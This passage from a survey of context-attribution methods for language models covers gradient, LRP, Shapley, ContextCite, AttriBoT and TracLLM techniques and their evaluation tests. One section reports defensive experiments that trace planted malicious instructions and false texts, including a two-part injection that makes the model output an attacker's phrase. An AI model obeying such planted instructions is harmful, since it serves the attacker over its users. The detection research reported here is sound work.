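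*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) criticises the rule for products. Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. Equal splitting gives the three numbers 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. Both orders compute the same function, and setting any one of the numbers to zero removes the full 24 in either case. Unlike plain and integrated gradients, relevance therefore depends partly on how the calculation is arranged.

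They also compared the scores with the effects of removing each word from short film reviews, using BERT, a small, older transformer. The average correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP, 0.52 for CP-LRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On longer reviews, the two forms of relevance propagation were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. This conflicts with the Mixtral result, where CP-LRP did far worse than AttnLRP. The models, tasks and measures all differ, so neither study shows which is better for a large model answering from documents.

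These methods do not fully conserve relevance. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier rules for transformers ignore positional encoding, the information about where each token stands in the text, so some of the relevance is lost.

### How softmax hides evidence

You et al. trace much of AttnLRP's error to softmax, which also causes trouble for plain gradients. Suppose two sentences both name New York, and a head gives each mention a weight of 0.49 and an unrelated word 0.02. If one mention's raw score falls, softmax shifts most of its weight to the other, and the head's output hardly changes. Edin, Csordás et al. (2025), in *GIM*, call this *attention self-repair*.

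The gradient of the answer's logit with respect to the raw score of token *j* is

*s*(*j*) × [*c*(*j*) − Σ *s*(*k*) *c*(*k*)]

where *s*(*j*) is the token's attention weight, *c*(*j*) is the effect on the logit per unit of weight, and the sum runs over all the tokens *k*. If *c* is 1 for both mentions and 0 for the unrelated word, the gradient for each mention is 0.49 × (1 − 0.98), or about 0.01. It is nearly zero even though the two mentions supply practically everything the head writes.

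Gradients can still reach the words "New York" through the information the head copies from them. But they underestimate the effect of whatever made the head attend there, such as the words "Space Needle" in the question. An attribution might therefore find the answer in the passage but miss the words that led the model to it.

GIM, short for *gradient interaction modifications*, makes three changes to the backward pass and leaves the model's answer as it is:

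1. It recomputes the attention weights with a higher *temperature*, which makes them more even. At GIM's setting of 2, the weights in the example become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The same formula then gives each mention about 0.04, four times as much as before.
2. It treats the scaling factors in the normalisation layers as constants. These layers keep the numbers at each position to a standard size, so they can also compensate when one component weakens.
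3. It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities, as AttnLRP does.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models with up to 9 billion parameters and six classification datasets. In one test, they replaced the highest-scoring tokens with spaces and measured the average fall in the model's output as a share of its original value. On FEVER, where the model checks a claim against evidence, the fall for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.69 with GIM, 0.65 with AttnLRP, 0.50 with integrated gradients and 0.46 with gradient × input. GIM had the best result in most combinations of model and dataset, but for Qwen2.5-1.5B on FEVER it scored 0.51, below AttnLRP's 0.61.

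The higher temperature helped most of the models but sometimes hurt the small Qwen model, and Edin and colleagues could not explain why. They also caution that raising the temperature changes the gradients in other ways, so the improvement may not come from correcting self-repair. None of the tasks required the model to write an answer from a document.

By a strict removal test, neither of two equivalent mentions contributed to the answer, because removing either one alone would not change it. Edin and colleagues compare the mentions to two soldiers who fire at a prisoner at the same moment. Both soldiers are responsible for the death, they argue, even though either shot alone would have been fatal. This view seems more useful for someone checking a document, because both mentions are worth reading.

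Grad-ELLM, the method introduced in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026), also replaces sharply peaked softmax weights with a more even measure of how well each token matches the head's query. It multiplies this measure by the information the head would copy and by the gradient of the answer's logit. Like LOCOS, it measures what a head writes as well as where it attends. On Llama and Mistral models, it did well in tests that removed high-scoring words, but no method was consistently best in tests that kept them.

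### From gradients to citations

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, produce citations from gradients with a method called MIRAGE. It first finds the words of the answer that depended on the documents, and traces only those:

1. Run the finished answer through the model with the documents and again without them. At each token, compare the two sets of next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL = Σ *P*(*t*) log [*P*(*t*) / *P*′(*t*)], where *P* is with the documents, *P*′ is without them, and the sum runs over all possible tokens *t*.
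2. Select the tokens whose divergence is at least one standard deviation above the average for that answer.
3. For each selected token *y*, find the token *y*′ that the model would have written there without the documents. Score every context token by the norm of the gradient of *p*(*y*) − *p*(*y*′), with the documents in place.
4. Keep the three highest-scoring context tokens, or the top 5%, and cite the documents that contain them.

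Suppose the answer is "The Space Needle is in New York". After "in", the model gives "New" a probability of 0.80 and "Seattle" 0.20 with the passage, and 0.01 and 0.99 without it. The divergence is about 3.2, so MIRAGE would probably select "New", with "Seattle" as the foil. It might well not select "York", because both runs contain "New" by then and a model is likely to continue with "York" with or without the passage.

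The method chooses the foil automatically, so nobody has to pick one. A true passage about Seattle would usually get no citation if the model could have answered without it. But because the cut-off in step 2 is relative, some tokens will usually pass it even when the documents had little effect on any part of the answer, and a sentence can lose its citation if the documents affected other sentences more.

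Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human judgement on questions and documents in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. They could test only the 1,144 of 4,720 cases in which the model reproduced the answer that people had judged. MIRAGE agreed with the annotators on 83.4% of the judgements, or 86.7% when 142 annotated examples helped to set the cut-off. A much larger entailment model agreed on 68.0% with the original text and 84.2% after machine translation into English. The annotators judged whether the documents supported the answer, so this agreement doesn't establish that the cited documents contributed to the model's answer.

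For longer answers, Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with citations that the models wrote themselves, scoring both with an entailment model. With MIRAGE, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 30.6 to 45.6 for Zephyr 7B. For LLaMA 2 7B it rose only from 26.0 to 27.6, as recall improved but precision fell. The models' own citations were a weak baseline, because both models left more than half of their sentences uncited.

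One disagreement shows how hard such results are to judge. Zephyr wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms. It cited a document that says a code will stop the siren once it has gone off, and the entailment model selected the same document. MIRAGE cited nothing, which Qi and colleagues count as correct because the document does not support the claim. But if the document led Zephyr to make that unsupported claim, a method that traces contribution should have returned it.

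Qi and colleagues expected the gradient in step 3 to affect citation quality considerably, and designed MIRAGE so that another attribution method could replace the gradient. GIM did better than gradient × input in nearly all of Edin and colleagues' later comparisons, which gives some reason to try it in MIRAGE. However, they did not test the contrastive norm that MIRAGE uses. Integrated gradients look like a riskier replacement because they had near-zero correlation with the effect of removing words in BERT.

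### What the computation costs

One backward pass can score every context token for a whole answer, because the answer's log-probability is a single sum. Attributing each answer token separately takes one pass per token. The table counts the runs for a 20-token answer, assuming MIRAGE selects five of those tokens.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm or gradient × input, whole answer | 1 | 1 |
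| Gradient norm or gradient × input, each token | 1 | 20 |
| Integrated gradients with 100 points, whole answer | 100 | 100 |
| AttnLRP with checkpointing, whole answer | 2 | 1 |
| MIRAGE | 2 | 5 |

Memory is often the tighter limit, because a backward pass needs intermediate values from every layer of the forward pass, and the number of values grows with the length of the documents. *Checkpointing* stores the values at only some layers and recomputes the others when the backward pass reaches them. Achtibat and colleagues put its memory use at roughly the square root of the number of layers, so a model with 32 layers would store about six layers' worth but need a second forward pass. Even with checkpointing, gradients can be slow to compute on long inputs, as the timings by Ding and colleagues showed.

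## Removing parts of the context and watching the answer change

A gradient predicts how the answer would respond if the numbers behind a sentence changed slightly. Anyone who can run the model again can delete the sentence and measure the response directly. *Leave-one-out* scoring does this for each source in turn. The model doesn't write a new answer each time. It reads the shortened context with the original answer attached, and a program adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of source *i* as:

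LOO(*i*) = log *p*(answer | all sources) − log *p*(answer | all sources except *i*)

A source's score is positive if it made the answer more probable and negative if it made the answer less probable, as a sentence naming a different city might.

Removing a source from the context is the most direct test of its contribution, because it involves running the model without that source. The method doesn't require choosing an attention head or a baseline. A score near zero is still ambiguous, because the model may have learned the fact in training and could give the same answer without the source.

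The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The method needs one run with the full context and another for each source. The Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues used as a test set, have 166 sentences on average, so a typical answer would take 167 runs. Doubling the length of the document roughly quadruples the computation, since there are twice as many runs and each reads twice as much text.

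### Two sentences that give the same answer

Suppose the altered Space Needle passage names New York in two sentences. The model gives "New York" a probability of 0.9 when the passage includes either sentence or both, and 0.1 when it includes neither. Removing one sentence leaves the probability at 0.9, so leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 0, even though removing both would lower the probability by 0.8.

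*Shapley values* avoid this result. They start from an empty context and add the sources one at a time, in every possible order. A source's score is the average amount by which it raises the probability when it is added. In this example there are two orders. Each sentence raises the probability by 0.8 when it comes first and by 0 when it comes second, so each gets 0.4. The scores add up to 0.8, the effect of both sentences together. For *n* sources, the formula is:

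φ(*i*) = Σ [|*R*|! (*n* − |*R*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*R* with *i*) − *v*(*R*)]

*R* is a set of other sources, |*R*| is the number of sources in it, *v* is the answer's probability with only those sources in the context, and the sum runs over every possible *R*. Twenty sentences have more than a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of random orderings of the sources.

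Suppose instead that the answer requires both sentences, so its probability is 0.9 with both and 0.1 otherwise. The table compares the two cases and adds a third test that puts one sentence alone in the context.

| Score for each sentence | Either sentence is enough | Both sentences are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sentence added to an empty context | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 |

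Each of the two simple tests misses one case completely. The Shapley value detects both cases but doesn't distinguish them, so a reader who sees a score of 0.4 can't tell whether the second sentence repeats the first or completes it. Running both simple tests would show which case it is.

### Fitting a formula to random removals

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes about half of the sources at a time:

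1. Draw a random mask that keeps or removes each source with equal probability.
2. Run the model on what remains, with the original answer attached, and record the answer's probability *p*.
3. Convert *p* to log [*p* / (1 − *p*)]. This is the *logit* of the probability, which is different from the raw score that a model gives a token. It can take any value, so it suits a linear formula better than a number confined between 0 and 1.
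4. Repeat for 32 or more masks, then fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from the sources that were present.
5. Use the coefficients of the formula as the attribution scores.

The formula is:

logit(*p*) ≈ *b* + Σ *w*(*i*) *v*(*i*)

Here *v*(*i*) is 1 if the mask kept source *i* and 0 if the mask removed it, *w*(*i*) is the source's score, and *b* is a constant. LASSO fits the scores by minimising the prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the scores, and this penalty sets most of them to exactly zero.

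The method can estimate the coefficients of 100 sentences from just 32 measurements because a statement usually depends on only a few of the sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer's probability, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects, so 32 masks were enough for a good fit. The number of masks required grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

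Cohen-Wang and colleagues called a sentence relevant only if removing it alone changed the probability of the model's statement by a factor of two or more. By this definition, at most six sentences were relevant for 95% of the statements that Llama-3-8B made about Natural Questions articles. For news summaries, the figure was 11. This count leaves out repeated evidence, because removing one copy leaves another in place, and a linear formula is likely to fail when evidence is repeated.

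In the two-sentence example, fitting the formula to all four combinations without the penalty gives both sentences credit, with a score of 2.2 each, although it predicts a probability of 0.25 with neither sentence when the true value is 0.1. The method becomes less reliable with more copies. If five sentences name New York, on average only one random mask in 32 removes them all. With 32 masks, there is a 36% chance that none does, and the results then provide no evidence that any of the five matters.

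In 2024, ContextCite with 32 masks matched or beat average attention, the gradient norm, sentence similarity and leave-one-out in tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Average attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Both measures used in these tests, the top-k drop and the LDS, are based on how well a method's scores predict the effects of removals, which favours ContextCite because it is fitted to removals.

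The scores are sometimes uninformative. In one of the printed examples, Llama-3-8B was given an article about the Australian politician Robert Askin and said that he represented the Liberal Party, but no sentence in the article scored above 0.04. The model may have learned this in training, or the article may have made it clear in many places. *Cited but Unused* (2026) gives the same two explanations for why ContextCite did no better than chance at identifying where another model's claims came from, in this case Qwen2.5-7B.

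### Cutting the cost of leave-one-out

AttriBoT speeds up leave-one-out in three ways, which a user can combine.

*Caching* avoids repeating the same work in every run. Because the computation for each token depends only on the text up to that point, removing sentence 50 doesn't change anything the model computed for sentences 1 to 49. The program stores those results and restarts from the point of the removal. This should theoretically halve the computation, but it made scoring about 1.6 times faster in practice, with the same scores except for rounding.

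*Hierarchical search* removes whole paragraphs before single sentences. For a document with ten paragraphs of eight sentences each, it would score the ten paragraphs, keep the two highest-scoring ones, and then remove their 16 sentences one at a time from a text a fifth as long. Ordinary leave-one-out would need 80 removals from the full document. The search assumes that removing a paragraph has about the same effect as the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, with a Llama model of 70 billion parameters, the correlation between that effect and that sum was 0.97. The assumption fails when the document states the answer twice. If both statements are in one paragraph, each scores zero even though the paragraph scores high. If they are in different paragraphs, the first round may discard both paragraphs.

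Using a *proxy model*, a smaller model that scores the large model's answer, reduces computation the most. The proxy computes how probable that answer is with and without each source. On HotpotQA, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter one, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. For more accurate scores, the large model can rescore a shortlist of sources selected by the proxy. A shortlist of ten from the 8-billion-parameter model contained 85% of the sources with exceptionally high scores in the large model.

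Together, these methods made scoring more than 300 times faster, which is about 30 times faster than generating the answer. Liu and colleagues also report that AttriBoT reproduced the large model's leave-one-out ranking as well as ContextCite did, with a small fraction of the computation. That comparison is a little unfair to ContextCite, because it measures a source's effect across many partial contexts and isn't designed to reproduce leave-one-out. A faster version of leave-one-out also still gives repeated evidence a score of zero. Agreement with sentences that people had marked as important is a more independent test, and on that test a 300-fold speed-up reduced average precision by only 10%.

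*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* proposes weakening many sources slightly at once, in random combinations, and using the derivatives of the answer's log-probability to estimate every leave-one-out score. For a given accuracy, the number of runs doesn't depend on the length of the context. The proof assumes that the answer responds smoothly enough as sources are gradually removed. So far the only test is a proof of concept with 12 short news items and a 1-billion-parameter model. At that scale, removing each item in turn may well be faster.

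### Searching a long context for several causes

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, wanted to find text that an attacker had planted in a long document, where several passages may each produce the same false answer. Their search looks for a chosen number of passages, *K*:

1. Divide the context into groups of neighbouring passages, until there are more than *K* groups.
2. Score each group, for instance with a Shapley value that treats the whole group as one source.
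3. Keep the *K* best groups and split each of them in half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each remaining group is a single passage.

With 200 passages and *K* = 5, the search begins with eight groups of 25 and reaches single passages in the sixth round. If each round uses 20 random orders, the search takes at most about 1,200 runs, compared with about 4,000 to compute Shapley values for all 200 passages.

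TracLLM also changes the scores. A Shapley value averages over all the orders, including those in which a passage is added too early to have any effect. For example, "Bob is taller than Charlie" does little to show that Alice is taller than Charlie until "Alice is taller than Bob" is also in the context. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest 20% of the increases. In both two-sentence examples, this would raise each sentence's score from 0.4 to 0.8, but the scores would no longer add up to the total effect. TracLLM runs the search with three kinds of score (this modified Shapley value, leave-one-out, and each group by itself) and keeps the highest score for each passage.

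Wang and colleagues inserted the same malicious instruction five times into documents of about 11,000 words from MuSiQue, and had each method return five passages. In a second test, they planted five false texts in a collection, and a search system retrieved 50 passages from it for each question. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the table shows the share of passages returned by each method that contained planted text, and the average time per answer.

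| Method | Precision, MuSiQue | Seconds | Precision, Natural Questions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Asking the model | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Each passage by itself | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| ContextCite, 500 masks | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
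| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |

Leave-one-out did badly, as the two-sentence example would suggest. The low figures for Shapley values came from using only 5 or 10 random orders. With 20 orders, Shapley values reached 0.95 on MuSiQue but took 1,876 seconds.

Testing each passage by itself did as well as TracLLM on MuSiQue in about a hundredth of the time. This worked because each planted instruction could produce the false answer on its own. Wang and colleagues then planted two texts that worked only together. One gave Bob's favourite phrase, and the other told the model to output it. For GPT-4o-mini, testing passages one at a time found 14% of the planted passages, whereas TracLLM found 95%. It seems sensible to start with the faster test and turn to a search like TracLLM if no single passage can produce the answer.

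A similarity search scored 0.72 on MuSiQue, the same as ContextCite. The planted instruction contained the false answer word for word, so a method could find it without measuring any effect on the model. A removal test gives stronger evidence that TracLLM finds causes. With three planted instructions, the model gave the attacker's answer in 77% of cases, and removing the five passages TracLLM selected reduced this to 3%.

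Wang and colleagues also prove that the search always keeps the responsible passages if it uses exact Shapley values, *K* is at least the number of responsible passages, and either any one of those passages is enough for the answer or all of them are necessary. Ordinary answers often mix these two kinds of dependence. For example, a date might appear in two passages, while a calculation with it depends on a third.

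*TokenShapley* (2025) computes Shapley values for single tokens without running the language model on reduced contexts. It treats the context tokens as examples in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts a token of the answer from the most similar examples. A context token gains credit when adding it changes the classifier's prediction to the correct token. Because the classifier is simple, the work of computing exact Shapley values grows with the square of the number of tokens instead of doubling with each new one. Considering only the nearest neighbours reduces the work further.

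However, these values describe the classifier, and only a token identical to the one in the answer can gain credit. For the answer token "York", TokenShapley can credit "York" in the passage but not a clue that led the model to New York without naming it. The method is therefore better suited to locating a copied name or number than to finding everything that led the model to it.

### When the answering model is closed

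Leave-one-out and ContextCite need the probability of the original answer given each shortened context, which many commercial services don't provide. A proxy model avoids this problem because it needs only the text of the answer and the documents. A company could send a question to a closed model and then score the answer with an open model on its own computers.

The scores then describe the open model, because they measure how much each passage raises the probability that the open model gives to the closed model's answer. Suppose the closed model used a fact stored in its weights, rather than the passage, to answer that the Space Needle is in Seattle, while a small open model had never learned the fact. Removing the passage would sharply reduce the open model's probability for "Seattle", so the passage would get a high score even though it contributed nothing to the closed model's answer.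 Smaller models generally store fewer facts, so this error is likely to exaggerate the role of the documents.

Liu and colleagues found high correlations for AttriBoT, but they compared models only within the Llama family and within the Qwen family. Models in a family share much of their design and training data. A closed model from another company may differ more, so the correlation may be lower, and nobody outside the company can compute the model's true scores to check.

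Wang and colleagues instead ran the closed model itself, GPT-4o-mini, on parts of the context and compared each new answer with the original using BLEU, a measure of word overlap. With three planted instructions per document, this method found 90% of the passages containing them. It has the advantage of testing the model that gave the answer, but it requires many paid requests. It also misses changes in probability that are too small to alter the wording, and it counts a harmless rewording as a change.

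### Inputs the model would not normally see

The main objection to these methods is that deleting text can create an input unlike anything the model would normally receive. If the answer then becomes less probable, the cause may be the missing information or the damage to the text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the second sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie. The deletion removes one fact and changes another, and the score combines both effects.

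Removing a smaller source is more likely to leave an unnatural input. A search system that returned five documents could easily have returned four, so removing a whole document usually leaves a natural input. Removing a sentence may break a reference, and removing a word often breaks the grammar. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words as sources, their formula predicted the effects of removal less accurately than it did with sentences. They suggest this is because words depend more strongly on one another than sentences do, or because each statement draws on more sources when the sources are words.

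One alternative is to leave the text where it is and prevent the model from attending to it. The removals used to train AT2 work in this way. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* gives each token a *survival weight* χ, which is 1 for a normal token and 0 for a masked one. An attention head's output is then:

output = Σ χ(*j*) exp(*a*(*j*)) *u*(*j*) / Σ χ(*j*) exp(*a*(*j*))

where *a*(*j*) is the head's raw attention score for token *j*, *u*(*j*) is the information it would take from that token, and the sums run over the tokens the head can see. Values between 0 and 1 fade a token out gradually. The mask has to apply in every layer and while the model reads the rest of the document, or later sentences could carry information from the masked one to the answer.

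Masking keeps the remaining tokens in their original positions, but the text still has a gap. With Charlie's sentence masked, the model could still connect "He" only with John. The training data probably contained few documents with gaps of this kind, so masking may replace one unusual input with another. Researchers haven't agreed on a standard way to weaken a source, and different methods can give different scores.

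Another option is to replace the text. A neutral placeholder preserves the length but may look odd. Replacing "New York" with "Los Angeles" produces a natural sentence, but the score then measures the effect of naming one city instead of the other, just as an integrated gradients score is relative to its baseline.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a single replacement by averaging over all of them. For a token at a given position, the score is:

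*A* = log [*p*(answer | text) / Σ *B*(*t*) *p*(answer | text with *t* in that position)]

The sum runs over every token *t* in the model's vocabulary, and *B*(*t*) is the probability of finding *t* at that position, given the words on both sides. A language model predicts only from left to right, so the method calculates *B*(*t*) with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of *t* after the earlier words by the probability of the later words after *t*, then rescales the results to add up to one. Tokens that fit naturally in the sentence therefore get most of the weight.

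This answers the objection well for single tokens, but it can give a low score to a token that the surrounding words make redundant. If the text says "New York", nearly all the weight after "New" may go to "York" itself, which would give "York" a score close to zero. Leave-one-out has a similar problem when the context contains a second copy of a sentence. Averaging over replacements also needs a separate run for every token in the vocabulary at each position, and many vocabularies contain over 100,000 tokens. Shilpika and colleagues tested the method on seven short prompts with models of fewer than 2 billion parameters, and they suggest keeping only the most likely replacements to save time. Averaging over all possible sentences would be impossible, so a version for whole sentences would have to sample a few plausible ones.

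### Training a model to cite what matters

Removals take a lot of compute partly because each new answer needs its own set. Some later methods do most of this computation in advance by using removals as training data. AT2 learns a combination of attention weights from random removals, and *Jevidence* (2026) learns a similar combination from leave-one-out scores.

*SelfCite* (2025) trains the language model itself to write better citations. The model proposes several citations for a statement. Each gets a higher reward if removing the cited sentences makes the statement less probable, and if the statement remains probable when only those sentences are left. *Preference optimisation*, which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs, then makes high-reward citations more likely. The method needs no hand-labelled citations and worked with a model of 8 billion parameters.

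The second part of the reward helps when evidence is repeated. If two sentences both mention New York, removing one has no effect, but either is enough to support the answer by itself, so a citation to either still gets some reward. A citation to an unrelated passage that shares a few words with the answer should get very little, although this depends on how well those words support the answer.

After training, the model writes its citations without extra runs. Each citation is a prediction of how removing the cited passage would change the answer, and it can be wrong in a particular case. To check an important claim, a user can still remove the passage and measure the change.

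## Testing whether an attribution is right

Nobody can look up which sentence a model used to write an answer, so researchers need another standard for testing attribution methods. They compare a method's scores with evidence that people have marked in the text, remove the highest-scored sources and measure the change in the answer, or build cases in which they already know which source the model used. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so a claim that attention beats gradients means little unless we know which test it is based on.

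### Agreement with marked evidence

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven datasets in which people marked the text that justifies each answer. It counts a selected span as matching a marked one if the two share more than half of the tokens that appear in either. For methods that score every token, it uses the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when the marked tokens have the highest scores.

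These tests measure support, which can differ considerably from contribution. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about documents, then blanked out the questions. The model kept its original choice on 64% of the items, so it often didn't need the question, though it may still have used it when it was available. A person would need the question to find the evidence, so an accurate attribution for this model might well differ from the evidence people marked.

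Ju and colleagues still give some weight to evidence marked by people. Methods based on gradients or removals don't use the annotations, so when their results match them, the match probably reflects something in the model. This argument doesn't apply to similarity search, which doesn't use the model. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports a related bias in tests of training-data attribution, where the labelled facts share so many words with the statement that simple word matching scores well.

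In DeYoung and colleagues' comparison, attention agreed best with the annotators, as measured by AUPRC, on five of the seven datasets. But on six of the seven, removing LIME's top-scored tokens affected the prediction more than removing those of any other method. LIME fits a linear formula to the model's outputs after random removals, much as ContextCite does. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, attention had an AUPRC of 0.525 and LIME only 0.073, about the same as random scores. On a set of short commonsense questions, random scores reached 0.594, higher than gradients (0.585) and LIME (0.544), so a fairly high AUPRC can be no better than chance.

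### Removing and keeping the top sources

A removal test uses the model's own behaviour as the standard. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures of this kind. The *top-k drop* is the effect of removing the *k* highest-scored sources:

top-k drop = log *p*(answer | all sources) − log *p*(answer | all except the top *k*)

The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests an attribution by removing random sets of sources. For each removal, adding up the remaining sources' scores gives a prediction of how probable the answer will be. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the answer's actual probabilities. It tests the scores of all the sources, whereas the top-k drop tests only the highest-scoring ones.

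DeYoung and colleagues use plain probabilities, and test what happens both without the selected text and with nothing else:

comprehensiveness = *p*(answer | all) − *p*(answer | all except the selection)

sufficiency = *p*(answer | all) − *p*(answer | the selection alone)

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Low sufficiency is good because the selection alone should keep the answer probable. Some later papers reverse the scale.

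Suppose the altered Space Needle passage has three sentences:

1. The Space Needle opened in 1962.
2. The tower stands in New York.
3. Visitors to New York can ride to the top.

This table gives invented probabilities for the answer "New York".

| Sentences in the context | Probability of "New York" |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.90 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.85 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.80 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
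| 3 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| None | 0.02 |

Leave-one-out gives the sentences scores of 0.41, 0.12 and 0.06. Sentence 1 scores highest because nothing else in the passage names the Space Needle, whereas if one mention of New York is removed, the other remains. Suppose an attention head gives the same sentences weights of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.30, and an annotator has marked sentence 2 as the evidence.

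| Test | Leave-one-out | Attention | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 drop | 0.41 | 0.12 | Leave-one-out |
| Comprehensiveness of the top sentence | 0.30 | 0.10 | Leave-one-out |
| Top-2 drop | 0.81 | 2.89 | Attention |
| Sufficiency of the top sentence (lower is better) | 0.85 | 0.40 | Attention |
| LDS over all eight combinations | 0.86 | 0.93 | Attention |
| Top sentence is the marked one | No | Yes | Attention |

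Even within one measure, the method that scores better can change with *k*. With *k* = 2, removing the two sentences with the highest attention scores deletes both mentions of New York, and the probability falls to 0.05. Removing the top two by leave-one-out, sentences 1 and 2, leaves one mention. Both rankings are partly right, since sentence 1 is the hardest to replace and sentence 2 is the most useful by itself.

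### Tests that resemble the methods they test

Ju and colleagues point out that a removal test is itself an attribution method. The top-1 drop, for instance, is the leave-one-out score of the chosen source, so no method can beat exact leave-one-out on it. The LDS favours ContextCite for a similar reason.

Ju and colleagues compared three attribution methods and found that each scored best on a different test. They scored the words of film reviews with leave-one-out, with a method that averages over likely replacements for each word, and with HEDGE, which replaces words with padding tokens. When they deleted the top-scored words, leave-one-out did best, with 0.541 against 0.477 for the averaging method and 0.466 for HEDGE. When they replaced those words with likely alternatives, the averaging method did best, with 0.391 against 0.378 for leave-one-out and 0.324 for HEDGE. HEDGE did best when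 they replaced the *unimportant* words with padding.

The results of Trinh and colleagues suggest the same bias in context attribution. On TyDi QA with Llama 3 8B, the LDS was 0.97 for ContextCite, 0.88 for AttriBoT, 0.64 for TracLLM and 0.39 for TokenShapley. TokenShapley is the only one of the four that does not run the model on reduced contexts, which may partly explain its low score.

Trinh and colleagues propose a measure based on correct answers instead of probabilities. They first find how much the full context improves the model's accuracy. They then calculate the share of this gain that the top passages recover by themselves and the share lost without them. The score is the square root of the product of these two shares. For Qwen3-8B, TracLLM's top passage recovered 86% of the gain, and removing it eliminated 44%, for a score of 0.62. ContextCite scored 0.33.

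TracLLM had the best score on the new measure in seven of the nine combinations of model and *k*, but ContextCite had the highest LDS for every model on all three main datasets. The two measures were computed on different datasets, which may explain some of the disagreement. The new measure still depends on removing text.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Deleting whole words leaves broken text, so some tests randomly set word embeddings to zero instead. *Soft-NS* (normalised soft sufficiency) keeps each word's embedding with a probability equal to the word's attribution score, and otherwise sets it to zero. *Soft-NC*, the comprehensiveness version, uses the score as the probability of setting the embedding to zero. Both measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change, relative to the effect of an all-zero input.

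Huang and Chan found that a method does better on these measures if it gives high scores in general. On long film reviews from IMDb, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention kept 17 and integrated gradients 18. Random scores then got 0.132 on Soft-NS, beating every established method in the comparison, including attention at 0.052 and integrated gradients at 0.089.

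To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score *s*(*i*) to a power α, chosen so that the average over the text's *m* words equals a target π:

(1/*m*) Σ *s*(*i*)^α = π

For example, scores of 0.64, 0.36 and 0.04 have an average of 0.35. With α = 0.5 they become 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, with an average of 0.53. This rescaling preserves the ranking of the words and lets every method keep the same expected amount of text. Huang and Chan repeated the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and took the area under the curve.

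The table gives averages over five datasets, three for classification and two for open-ended writing. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Llama, keeping | Llama, removing | Mistral, keeping | Mistral, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Gradient × input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
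| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline input back through the model, and Value Zeroing blanks out a token's representation inside the model. No method was best on both the keeping and removal tests. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, had the highest average for removal with both models but came seventh of nine for keeping.

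Grad-ELLM's lead on the removal measure with Llama depends heavily on one dataset, BoolQ. The measure can exceed 1, and scores on BoolQ ranged from 1.56 to 2.40, so BoolQ dominates the average. Across the other four datasets, Value Zeroing and attention both average 0.57 and Grad-ELLM averages 0.55. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model by its results on these same measures, which gives it some advantage.

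On Mistral, the removal measure hardly separated any method from chance. Most methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the text remained. Huang and Chan could not tell whether this was because the model needs the surrounding words or because the methods rank the most important words badly.

### Deletion, replacement and random baselines

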